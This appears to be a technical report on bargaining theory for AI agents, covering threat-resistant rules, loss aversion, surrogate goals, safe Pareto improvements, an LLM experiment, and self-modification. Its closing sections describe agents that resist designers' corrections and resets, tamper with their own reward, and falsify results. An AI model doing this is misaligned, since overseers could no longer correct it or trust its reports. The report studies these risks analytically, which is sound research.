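If the agent and the client can pay each other, only the difference between their fallbacks matters. The game is then zero-sum, with the agent committing to whatever makes its lead largest and the client to whatever makes that lead smallest. Leaving gives the agent a larger lead whatever the client does, and the client's best response is to leave too, so the value of the game is a lead of 20 for the agent.

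Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call the result the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. If A and B are the two parties' payoffs, it is

$$v_1 = \tfrac12 \max(A+B) + \tfrac12\,\text{val}(A-B) \qquad v_2 = \tfrac12 \max(A+B) - \tfrac12\,\text{val}(A-B)$$

where val is the value of the zero-sum game. The greatest joint payoff here is 200, so the agent gets 100 + 10 = 110 and the client gets 90. They both join the project, and the agent pays the client 10. Kalai and Kalai show that for two parties who can pay each other, the main theories with variable threats, including those of Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, all give this answer.

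Suppose the client also has a weapon that would destroy 50 units of the agent's payoff and none of its own. If the talks fail, the client will leave and use the weapon, so the fallback changes from (60, 40) to (10, 40). The agent's lead is now −30, and the coco value is 85 for the agent and 115 for the client, which is 25 more than the client would get without the weapon, even though it never uses it.

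The weapon is worth having even if using it would also hurt the client. If using it would lower the client's payoff by 20, the fallback is (10, 20) and the client still gets 105. Any weapon that would hurt its target more than its owner raises the owner's share, and that share has no upper limit. With a weapon that would destroy 500 of the agent's payoff without hurting the client, the client would get 340, and the agent would have to hand over everything it earns from the project plus another 140 from elsewhere.

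Harsanyi extended the approach to larger groups in 1963, and *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) credits Nash with the key idea. The method considers every way of splitting the players into two coalitions, and each player's share depends on what its coalitions can achieve. The post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus that of the opposing one. An agent built to accept such deals therefore gives everyone it meets a reason to find ways of hurting it.

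The calculation assumes that parties can commit to their threats. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) tested what happens when they can't. Pairs negotiated over 100 tokens by exchanging offers in real time, with known payoffs if they failed to agree. In some versions, one person could respond to a failed negotiation with a "nuclear option" that devastated the other's payoff and badly damaged their own. Each pair met only once, so someone who cared only about their own payoff would never use it.

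People without the option earned considerably less when their partner had it, but the holders did not generally earn more. Some of the loss came from holders using the option. The option also led to agreements that left the pair worse off than no deal, because in some rounds their payoffs without a deal added up to more than 100. In one version, the holder had to activate the option first, in view of the other person. Activating it helped the holder only against people who bargained especially hard. These results don't support the coco value's prediction that the holder profits, but they suggest that the other person loses even when using the option would be irrational.

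### A fallback that weapons don't move

A later post in the same series, from 2022, proposes the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. Its author wanted a rule that gives players the same result even after they all receive buttons that let them destroy other players' utility without reducing their own. The rule also had to achieve the greatest joint payoff, give each player at least what it could guarantee by itself, ignore duplicate options, and change the result only slightly when payoffs change slightly. The author gave up the condition that an extra option never hurts its owner. The coco value meets that condition, and it rewards weapons because a weapon is an extra option.

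An alternative is to assume that each side will do whatever is best for itself if the talks fail, and to split the gains over that outcome equally. If the client is almost indifferent between an action that leaves the agent with 60 and one that leaves it with nothing, a tiny change in the client's payoffs could make it switch from the first to the second. This would lower the agent's fallback by 60 and its share by 30.

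For two players, the ROSE value averages two imaginary negotiations, each with a different player moving first. The first mover chooses an action and assumes that the other will respond in its own interest. It then pays the other just enough to choose the response with the greatest joint payoff instead. The most the first player can claim this way is

$$S_1 = \max_a \Bigl[\max_b\,(A + B) - \max_b B\Bigr]$$

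where a is its own action and b is the other player's response. S₂ is the same quantity with the roles reversed, and the first player's ROSE value is

$$\tfrac12 \max(A+B) + \tfrac12\,(S_1 - S_2)$$

In the project example, the agent can move first by joining. The client's best response is also to join, which is worth 80 to it, so the agent can claim 200 − 80 = 120. If the client moves first, it can claim 200 − 120 = 80. The ROSE value is therefore 120 for the agent and 80 for the client, which is what each gets from the project.

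If the client uses its weapon, the joint payoff and the agent's best-response payoff both fall by 50, so the client can still claim only 80.

| Client's weapon | Coco value (agent, client) | ROSE value (agent, client) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110, 90 | 120, 80 |
| Destroys 50, costs 20 to use | 95, 105 | 120, 80 |
| Destroys 50, free to use | 85, 115 | 120, 80 |
| Destroys 500, free to use | −140, 340 | 120, 80 |

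When a deal needs both parties' consent, the fallback still matters under the ROSE approach, but only as a limit on how much each can ask for. Two parties who divide 100 units with fallbacks of 0 and 40 get 30 and 70, as under Nash's rule, because the first can't ask for more than 60. The two rules differ when one party's fallback gets much worse without changing these limits. Suppose the law requires any deal to give each party at least 20, which is also what each would have without a deal. Both rules then divide the units equally. If the first party's fallback falls to −1,000, Nash's rule gives it only the minimum of 20, while the ROSE approach still gives it 50.

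The author admits that the protection fails against conditional threats. Suppose the agent can choose plan A, which gives it 100 and the client 20, or plan B, which gives them 40 and 60. The client can do nothing except make payments, so the ROSE value is 100 for the agent and 20 for the client. The client then acquires a device that destroys 90 units of the agent's payoff only if the agent chooses plan A. If the client moves first and switches it on, the agent's best response is plan B, because plan A would now give it only 10. The client can then claim 60 instead of 20. Averaged over both orders of play, the client gets 40 and the agent 80. Threats therefore still benefit the client, but making them more severe soon stops helping, since a device that destroyed 900 units would gain the client no more.

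If the players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, and the players must then negotiate over which one to use. The author did not prove that every such game has a solution. An earlier version for three or more players could leave someone with less than they could secure alone. The author fixed this by having the players join the negotiation in a random order.

One commenter objected that the rule would ruin an honest baker. Bob has baked some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Both are worth nothing to him, so one cent is enough to make him give it to her. If Bob asks before baking, and the ingredients cost $1, Alice should promise $1.01, which leaves him a profit of one cent. If the bread is worth $5 to Alice, Bob gets $2.50 under the coco value, because he can threaten to throw it away.

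The baker's problem arises because the ROSE value never gives any player more than the most it could earn in the original game without payments. The rule treats throwing away bread much like pressing a button that destroys utility, since both make Alice worse off and gain Bob nothing. This is another form of the problem of telling threats from offers. Adopting the ROSE value removes much of the reward for building weapons, but also some of the reward for making things that only other people want.

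### Whom does loss aversion help?

Under Nash's rule, a risk-averse party gets less. For example, two parties are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If one values x units at √x and the other values every unit equally, the first gets about 33. Shalev (1997) finds in *Loss Aversion and Bargaining* that loss aversion has a similar effect, but only for some reference points.

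Suppose the first party has λ = 2, the second has no loss aversion, and both fallbacks are zero. Shalev applies Nash's rule to utilities that include the extra weight on losses.

| What the first party expects | What it gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 |
| 33 | 33 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 50 |

A party that expects nothing can't end up with less than it expected, so its loss aversion has no effect. A party that expects 60 counts both the deal and the fallback as losses, so λ doubles the weight of both and cancels out. At expectations between these, the fallback would be a loss while a deal may not be, which makes the party more anxious to agree. A party that expects any amount between 33 and 50 receives that amount.

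Shalev assumes that each party can influence what the other expects, for example by appearing confident, but can't manipulate its own expectations. The second party would therefore talk the first one down from 50 to 33, and would gain nothing by going further. In general, there is only one self-fulfilling pair of expectations that neither party can profitably shift. With λ defined as in the rest of this report, it gives the first party this share of the gains:

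$$\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

In the earlier contract talks, where the parties divide 200 units with fallbacks of 60 and 40, an agent with λ = 2 would get 93 from a client with no loss aversion, instead of 110. If both have λ = 2, they split the gains equally, although expectations alone could sustain any share from a third to two thirds. Shalev also shows that if the same parties bargain repeatedly and adjust their expectations to the last result, they approach this division, provided their influence on each other fades.

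Rejected offers can also serve as reference points. *Alternating offers bargaining with loss aversion* (Driesen, Perea ý Monsuwé and Peters, 2012) studies bargainers who take turns making offers and count anything below the best offer they have turned down as a loss. A bargainer's power again falls with its own loss aversion and rises with the other side's. An agent with this reference point has a reason not to turn down a good offer, because accepting less later would count as a loss.

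Loss aversion can help a bargainer whose reference point is its own contribution. In *Reference points in sequential bargaining* (Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues), two equally loss-averse players divide a sum they both contributed to. If delay shrinks the sum by 10% a round and losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), a first mover who contributed three quarters gets 70%, compared with 53% without loss aversion. A first mover who contributed a quarter gets 33%. The larger contributor can credibly hold out because accepting a small share now would be a loss that a counteroffer could reduce.

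| Reference point | Effect of loss aversion |
|---|---|
| The value of walking away | None, because no player accepts less |
| The expected deal, which the other side can influence | Hurts the more loss-averse side |
| The best offer already rejected | Hurts the loss-averse side and helps its opponent |
| Each side's contribution | Helps the larger contributor |

A designer who has other reasons to make an agent loss-averse can limit the harm this does in a negotiation by fixing the agent's reference point at its fallback outcome before talks begin.

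### Experiments with frames and contributions

Shalev reports that negotiators in a 1985 experiment by Max Bazerman, Thomas Magliozzi and Margaret Neale were more likely to reach agreement when the same outcomes were described as gains rather than losses, and that two other studies, from 1985 and 1987, found similar results. The experimenters suggested that people give up part of a prospective gain more readily than something they already possess.

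This seems to conflict with Shalev's own result, in which loss-averse parties concede more. The difference may lie in the reference point. A loss frame can make every possible deal look worse than the reference, as for the party in the table that expects 60. Each unit lost by conceding then hurts as much as each unit lost in a breakdown, so the extra pressure to agree disappears. This explains why such people don't concede more, but not why some negotiations fail, because the models assume that the parties always reach a deal.

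Brekke and colleagues tested their theory about contributions on students at a Norwegian business school. Each student contributed 20 or 60 units to a shared sum, and the students then took turns making offers. In one version the students received their contributions at random. In the other they earned them by decoding strings of letters, a task meant to make the contributions feel like their own. The table shows the average share that went to the student responding to an offer, and its last column gives the theory's prediction with λ = 2.

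| Responder's and proposer's contributions | Random | Earned | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| 20 and 60 | 41% | 34% | 30% |
| 60 and 20 | 48% | 45% | 67% |
| 60 and 60 | 47% | 48% | 48% |

The theory's predictions hold fairly well when the proposer contributed more, although the difference between random and earned contributions is only suggestive (p = 0.07). They fail when the responder contributed more, since those responders got slightly less than half. Brekke and colleagues suggest that people apply whichever standard of fairness favors them, so a proposer asks for a proportional split after contributing more and an equal split after contributing less. The responder may accept either, because a proposer who received a counteroffer could end the talks and leave both with nothing. In a pilot study where nobody could end the talks, earned contributions did help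 responders, but Brekke and colleagues set those results aside because the observations may not have been independent.

A separate test used the value of walking away as the reference point. Students divided 80 units, and a responder who walked away received an option worth either 20 or 60, while the proposer got nothing. When the proposer's own option was worth 20, responders with an option of 20 averaged 47–48% of the sum, and those with an option of 60 averaged 70%. As the theory predicts, these averages were almost the same whether students had earned their options or received them at random. But responders walked away in 41% of matches with earned options and 26% of those with random ones, and in theory they should rarely need to.

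## Changing the utility function so that threats do less harm

A bargaining rule that ignores weapons protects an agent only if the other side accepts the rule. A designer can change the agent's utility function without the other side's agreement, either to limit how much a threatener can extract or to make threats harmless when someone carries them out.

### A floor under utility

An agent with a utility floor stops caring how much worse things get once they fall to a chosen level L:

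$$U_{\text{floor}}(x) = \max\bigl(U(x),\, L\bigr)$$

Baumann credits Stuart Armstrong with a cut-off of this kind. Suppose an agent has 100 units and values each equally. If it refuses an outsider's demand, there is a 50% chance that the outsider will reduce the agent's holdings to some lower level. The table shows the most the agent will concede.

| Threatened result | No floor | Floor at −500 | Floor at 0 |
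|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| −200 | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| −1,000 | 550 | 300 | 50 |

With the floor at 0, the outsider gets no more by threatening an outcome worth −1,000 to the principal than by threatening one worth 0. If it therefore makes the smaller threat and carries it out, the principal loses 100 units instead of 1,100.

The drawback is that the agent treats all results below the floor alike. If an accident leaves it at −200 and it could recover to −20, it has no reason to try, because it counts both as 0. At −20, it would accept a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of −1,000, because it values that gamble at 0.1. The gamble lowers the principal's average result by about 970 units. An outsider who can push the agent below its floor can sell it gambles like this one. The buyer described earlier, who treated all losses above $1 million as equally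 bad, had the same weakness.

A designer can make such mistakes rare by setting the floor so low that a deliberate attack could reach it but bad luck or incompetence probably wouldn't. But a lower floor gives less protection. With a floor of −500, the agent in the table still concedes up to 300.

Another version replaces the flat stretch with a dip. Suppose any result x below −100 has a utility of −100 + 1,000/|x|. Then −200 has a utility of −95 and −1,000 has a utility of −99, so the agent still prefers the milder disaster, but it considers no result worse than exactly −100. A threatener would therefore aim for a result of −100. The agent wrongly prefers −200 to −100, but this matters only if it ends up near the dip.

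### Surrogate goals

A floor doesn't reduce the harm above it. A surrogate goal is meant to redirect threats towards something the principal doesn't care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, while he worked at the center. Baumann coined the name in 2017.

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her utility function so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out this threat, she survives.

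A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the harm from failed threats without changing how often the target gives in. Suppose a target concedes 40 units 70% of the time, and otherwise the threatener carries out the threat, losing 10 units to cause a harm of 100. The target loses 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58 units on average. If the threat is against a surrogate goal and the threatener still loses 10 units by carrying it out, the target loses only 28 units on average, as measured by its original goals. The threatener gains 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25 units on average in both cases, so it has no reason to object. The threatener still benefits from extortion, but a designer can combine a surrogate goal with other defences, such as a policy of refusing threats.

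Baumann chose the sphere because objects like it almost never occur naturally, so the goal shouldn't interfere with Alice's other choices. A designer could also make Alice mind a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat, but Alice would then need a reliable way to recognise threats.

The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would target both goals. Even if the goals are separate, Bob might threaten both her life and the sphere to maximize his threat. Baumann suggests making larger spheres count as worse, without limit, so that Bob can strengthen his threat by choosing a larger sphere instead.

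Bob must also believe that Alice cares about the sphere. If he doesn't, he will threaten her life, and she is no worse off than before the change. Once she has the goal, she has a reason to hide it, since anyone who knows about it can use it against her. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* also points out that credibility can conflict with non-interference. People judge what an agent values by what it does, but an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal almost never acts on it. The agent could put resources into the goal to prove that it is real, or its designers could let others inspect its goals directly.

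Finally, the change should leave threats exactly as attractive as they were. If the surrogate is harder to threaten than the original goal, threateners lose out and may punish the agent for adopting it. If it is easier, perhaps because making platinum spheres is legal and murder is not, the agent will face more threats. Which is easier can also change with the price of platinum. Baumann suggests a surrogate that becomes harder or easier to threaten as the original goal does. Burning money has this property, since a threatener who would have spent $100 on doing harm can burn $100 instead.

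Private information makes neutrality harder to achieve. Suppose the agent believes that either threat would cost Bob 20 to carry out, but Bob knows that the sphere would cost him 22. He will threaten the original goal. A designer can allow for this by making the surrogate cheaper to threaten, but the agent then has to concede more. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), also by Baumann, estimates the extra concession with Nash's bargaining rule. If carrying out the threat costs the target T and the threatener C, and α measures the threat's credibility from 0 to 1, the rule gives a concession of

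$$R = \frac{\alpha\,(T - C)}{2}$$

With α = 0.5 and T = 100, lowering C from 20 to 10 raises the concession from 20 to 22.5.

Surrogate goals can also fail when several people share the original goal. Suppose Alice and two relatives would each pay 20 to save her life, but each has adopted a different surrogate goal. Bob can get 60 by threatening her life but only 20 by threatening any one surrogate, so he will threaten her life.

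Baumann also considers choosing a surrogate event that the principal would welcome, so that carrying out a threat would do good. He thinks this version is particularly brittle. Unless the surrogate goal is dormant, for example, the agent would work to prevent something its principal wants.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses the term "safe Pareto improvement" for a change that leaves nobody worse off regardless of how the parties would otherwise have behaved. Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements.

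In the paper's main example, two countries want the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. A representative can claim the desert with an army or hold back, and if both send armies there is a war. The countries can't predict what their representatives will do. But each country can tell its representative to claim the desert by sending only a leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, but a clash does no damage. Each instruction takes effect only if the other country gives a matching one, because otherwise a country that kept its army could take the desert.

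Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the changed game, and Π the outcome the representatives reach. The change is safe if, for every player i,

$$u_i\bigl(\Pi(\Gamma^s)\bigr) \ge u_i\bigl(\Pi(\Gamma)\bigr) \quad \text{with certainty}$$

where each uᵢ is the player's real utility, not the one it gives its representative. To prove that a change is safe, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. Representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. They also play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and in the scale and zero of each player's utility.

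*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a numerical example based on the game of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and if both dare, the result is a disaster. The players agree to write their choices on paper first, and commit to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
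|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. The extra value comes from an option to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never choose this option on its own. If only player 1 dared on paper, player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 to player 2. If both dared on paper, they both actually dare with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

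The players could also avoid disaster by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 3 to each. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 from the original game and refuses the coin toss. They can accept the paper version without agreeing on how the original game would go, because neither does worse in any row.

### Players who do have forecasts

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the players cannot or will not assign probabilities to what their representatives will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers players who do assign probabilities and maximise expected utility. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is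 worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both principals get 0. If each assistant expects the other to yield, each insists on its own principal's favourite slot and the meeting doesn't happen.

Each player in this model submits a program that can read the other's code. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both programs followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and the other program also renegotiates, each program offers a set of outcomes that would be better for both players. They choose an outcome that appears in both sets, or follow their original plans if there is none.

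DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, making generous enough offers never lowers a player's expected utility, as calculated from its own beliefs. Offers are generous enough if, when both players make them, each gets at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the example, each player is then sure of 1 instead of risking 0. The offer doesn't reward an assistant for insisting on its favourite slot, since it would also have got 1 by yielding.

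The proof assumes that the players commit at the same time, can read each other's programs exactly, and are certain that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni later pointed out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the program makes its fallback offer unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder. He expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not yet confirmed it formally.

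### The caravan and the bandits

In 2021 Vojta Kovařík objected that people who know about harmless threats may bargain differently because of them. In his example, a merchant sends out a caravan that earns 10, and bandits may ambush it. The merchant and the bandits each spend 1 on food, though bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage instead. If armed bandits demand a share and the caravan gives in, the struggle destroys goods worth 2 and the two sides split the rest, leaving each with 3. If the caravan resists, each side gets −2.

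Suppose the bandits can instead come unarmed, and the caravan agrees to treat them as if they were armed. Nothing gets destroyed, so if the caravan gives in, each side gets 4. The merchant and the bandit leader choose their instructions in advance, and the merchant's payoff is listed first.

| Merchant's instruction | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
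| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whatever the merchant does, the bandits do better unarmed. A merchant who realises this instructs the caravan to resist, which gives the merchant 9 instead of 4. The bandits end up with −1, although they would have had 3 if nobody had thought of unarmed demands. The merchant doesn't need to be certain that the bandits are unarmed, since resisting is better on average once more than half of them are. Resistance can also spread without anyone planning it, if merchants whose caravans resist earn more and others copy them.

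If the bandits could earn 1 by farming, they would give up banditry. That seems good unless they are rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters and live on what they take from caravans. If they leave to farm, the merchant stays at home, so the merchant gets 0 and they get 1, instead of 3 each. Bandits who can visibly commit first will refuse to disarm, so the caravan gives in and each side gets 3, as it would without surrogate threats.

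One reply is that the merchant should make a stronger commitment, to resist exactly as often as it would if all bandits were armed. Bandits should then come unarmed only to caravans with this commitment. A merchant known for keeping this commitment would lose less to bandits than its competitors. But the merchant would have to prove how it would have acted in a world without unarmed demands, and that world might differ from this one in many ways.

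The parties could also delegate the bargaining. Suppose two companies pay their lawyers as if a harmless outcome were harmful. The lawyers then have a reason to concede as often as before, even if their clients ask them to hold firm. This fails if the companies respond by hiring more aggressive lawyers.

DiGiovanni suggests that it matters whether an agent gets its surrogate goal before or after its bargaining demands are fixed. If it gets the goal first, it can set the demands itself, and because it cares about threats to the surrogate, it has a reason not to provoke them by demanding too much. A principal who sets the demands before giving the agent the goal lacks that reason.

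DiGiovanni also distinguishes two promises an agent might make about its demands. Under participation independence, the agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the scheme. Under foreknowledge independence, its demands are also the same as if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. A merchant who expects unarmed bandits and tells the caravan to resist everyone keeps the first promise, because armed bandits meet the same resistance. But the merchant breaks the second, having been willing to tell the caravan to give in if the bandits were known to be armed. The caravan game suggests that the first promise isn't enough to protect the bandits, but researchers have not settled whether the second is necessary.

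### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to a harmless threat as they would to a harmful one. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its business directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours if he refuses, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

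The goal was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The main methods were:

- **Prompting:** The instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Three-step scaffolding:** The model checks for a surrogate threat, rewrites any it finds as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
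- **Fine-tuning:** The researchers train the model further on examples that pair surrogate threats with responses to ordinary ones. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

The scaffolding uses separate conversations to address a problem like the merchant's. A model may be less willing to give in if it knows that nobody will get hurt, so in the last step it sees only what looks like an ordinary threat.

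Fine-tuning came closest to the original responses, three-step scaffolding came almost as close, and prompting did much worse. The researchers measured error as the average squared difference in the probability of giving in, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. Their estimated errors on those threats were below zero, which is possible because the estimate subtracts sampling noise.

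The researchers tested for interference using 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. An ideal surrogate goal would leave the model's choices in these scenarios unchanged.

| Method | Approximate change in choices without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Just over 5% |
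| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall. Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour scaffolding because it handled surrogate threats almost as well as fine-tuning did and had the fewest side effects. Scaffolding worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

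The results appeared in April 2026, but the researchers used November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. They did the fine-tuning in April 2024. The exact error rates are therefore a poor guide to current models. The advantage of scaffolding may last longer, since it comes from keeping the surrogate threat out of the final conversation.

The models' original behaviour also depended partly on their instructions. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions to correct both problems, so a designer whose agent has different instructions would need to repeat the test.

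The experiments included no threateners, so they don't show whether anyone would switch to burning money. A threatener has no reason to switch if the agent treats both threats alike. DiGiovanni proposes making the surrogate threat cost the threatener slightly less for the same effect. For example, the agent could be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener 10 as to an ordinary one that would cost 11.

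The models could only give in or refuse, but a real target has other options. A business facing a negative advertising campaign could run positive advertisements, and it is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by measuring how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat.

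## Checking whether the agent would keep its own baseline

A fixed reference point, a utility floor or a surrogate goal protects an agent only while the agent keeps it. A program may be able to edit its own code, and an agent that writes instructions for a successor chooses the successor's preferences. The test is whether the agent, judging by its present preferences, would give up resources to make its successor's preferences different from its own.

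Let U be the agent's present utility function, and let $\pi_S$ be what a successor with preferences S would do. The agent has no reason to change if, for every S,

$$E[U(\pi_U)] \ge E[U(\pi_S)]$$

An agent with absolute utility U passes this check if nobody else reacts to a change in its utility. A successor that shares U picks the plan that ranks highest under U, so no other successor can do better under U. Suppose the agent from the contract talks values each unit equally, and its successor will choose between 105 units for certain and the gamble worth 108 on average. A successor with a reference point of 100 and λ = 2 would take the certain 105, which is worth 3 units less to the agent than the gamble. The agent would give up as many as 3 units to keep that reference point out of its successor.

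Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give the same argument for a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. If it considers changing its goal to thumbtacks, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, because it hasn't switched yet.

### Two conditions for keeping a goal

The argument depends on how the agent evaluates its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The paper compares three ways of evaluating such actions.

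| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Attitude to changing its utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its future policy | Wants to |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will really have | Avoids harmful changes |

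In the paper's example, a chess program earns rewards for winning and discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens. The hedonistic agent does so at once because, with a discount factor of 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, the most any plan can be worth. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee that the change would affect its play, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win after the change, so it leaves its utility function alone.

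Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal under its original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues' result holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

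A realistic agent will keep its utility function, including any mistakes in it, and resist designers who want to correct it. If its designers meant it to learn better values by replacing that function over time, it will want to stop learning. It can still tamper with the evidence, for example by altering the chess software to report wins that never happened.

### Why a moving reference point fails

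An agent whose reference point follows its holdings can meet both of the realistic agent's conditions and still want to change its reference point. Suppose the agent has the 1992 value function, with an exponent of 0.88 and λ = 2.25, and uses plain probabilities. It knows that it will lose 100 tomorrow, and that someone will then offer it a bet with even odds of winning back the 100 or losing another 100.

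| Reference point | Refuse the bet | Take the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings before the loss | −129 | −119 | Take it |
| Holdings after the loss | 0 | −36 | Refuse it |

Measured from the reference point before the loss, refusing the bet means a certain loss of 100, which weighs 2.25 × 100^0.88, or about 129. Taking the bet means an even chance of losing 200 or nothing, which weighs half of 238, or about 119. The bet looks better because diminishing sensitivity makes the second 100 hurt less than the first. Once the reference point has moved, the bet is an even chance of gaining or losing 100, and loss aversion makes it unattractive. This is time inconsistency, because what the agent now prefers for its later choice differs from what it will prefer when it chooses.

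If the agent foresees the change, it will want to freeze its reference point at its present holdings. It would give up at most about 7 units to do this, because an even chance of losing 7 or 207 is about as bad to it as losing 100 for certain. But the bet is fair, so whatever the agent gives up lowers its average result in units by the same amount.

An agent that doesn't foresee the change can lose more. An outsider could charge it 7 units today for a contract to take the bet. After the loss, the agent would pay up to 23 to cancel the contract, because a loss of 23 weighs slightly less than 36. It ends up 30 units poorer than if it had never bought the contract, and without the bet in either case. A tester can check for this by asking the agent to choose in advance, then asking again after its holdings change.

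### What freezing costs

Freezing the reference point ends the inconsistency, but the agent's caution then stays centred on what it held on the day of the freeze, even as its circumstances change. The table shows the smallest win for which the agent would risk losing 100 on a 50-50 bet.

| Present holdings | Smallest acceptable win |
|---|---|
| 100 below the frozen reference point | 88 |
| At the reference point | 251 |
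| 1,000 above the reference point | 101 |

After a lasting loss of 100, the agent accepts a bet that loses 6 units on average, because it has no new reference point from which it would reject the bet. After a gain of 1,000, it accepts nearly fair bets, so a designer who added loss aversion to make it protect its current holdings loses that protection.

The date on which the agent freezes its reference point also matters, because an outsider who can lower the agent's holdings just before then sets its attitude to risk from then on. A designer who wants a fixed reference point should therefore choose its level rather than let the agent decide when to freeze it. If circumstances may change, the principal can reset the level on agreed dates. A realistic agent would have a reason to resist these resets, so it must not control them.

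### Agents that could lower their own expectations

An agent that measures results against its expectations may prefer to expect less. Suppose an agent with pure gain-loss utility and λ = 2 expected 120 units and is about to receive 105, which counts as −30. The agent would pay up to 60 units to have its expectation lowered to 60 first. Paying 60 would leave it with 45, which is 15 below the new expectation and so also counts as −30.

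This agent is hedonistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because it judges the result by the reference point it will have afterwards. If it judged by its current expectation of 120, it would gain nothing by lowering that expectation, but it would want to keep its reference point from changing. With a reference point of 120, it values the gamble from the contract talks at −24 and a certain 105 at −30, so it prefers the gamble. A successor that had come to expect 105 would value the gamble at −4.5 and refuse it.

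Lower expectations can also lead the agent to plan badly. If it convinces itself that it will get only 60 elsewhere, it may accept a contract worth 65 when 105 was available. A designer can reduce this risk by storing the forecast used for planning separately from the reference point and preventing the agent from editing either.

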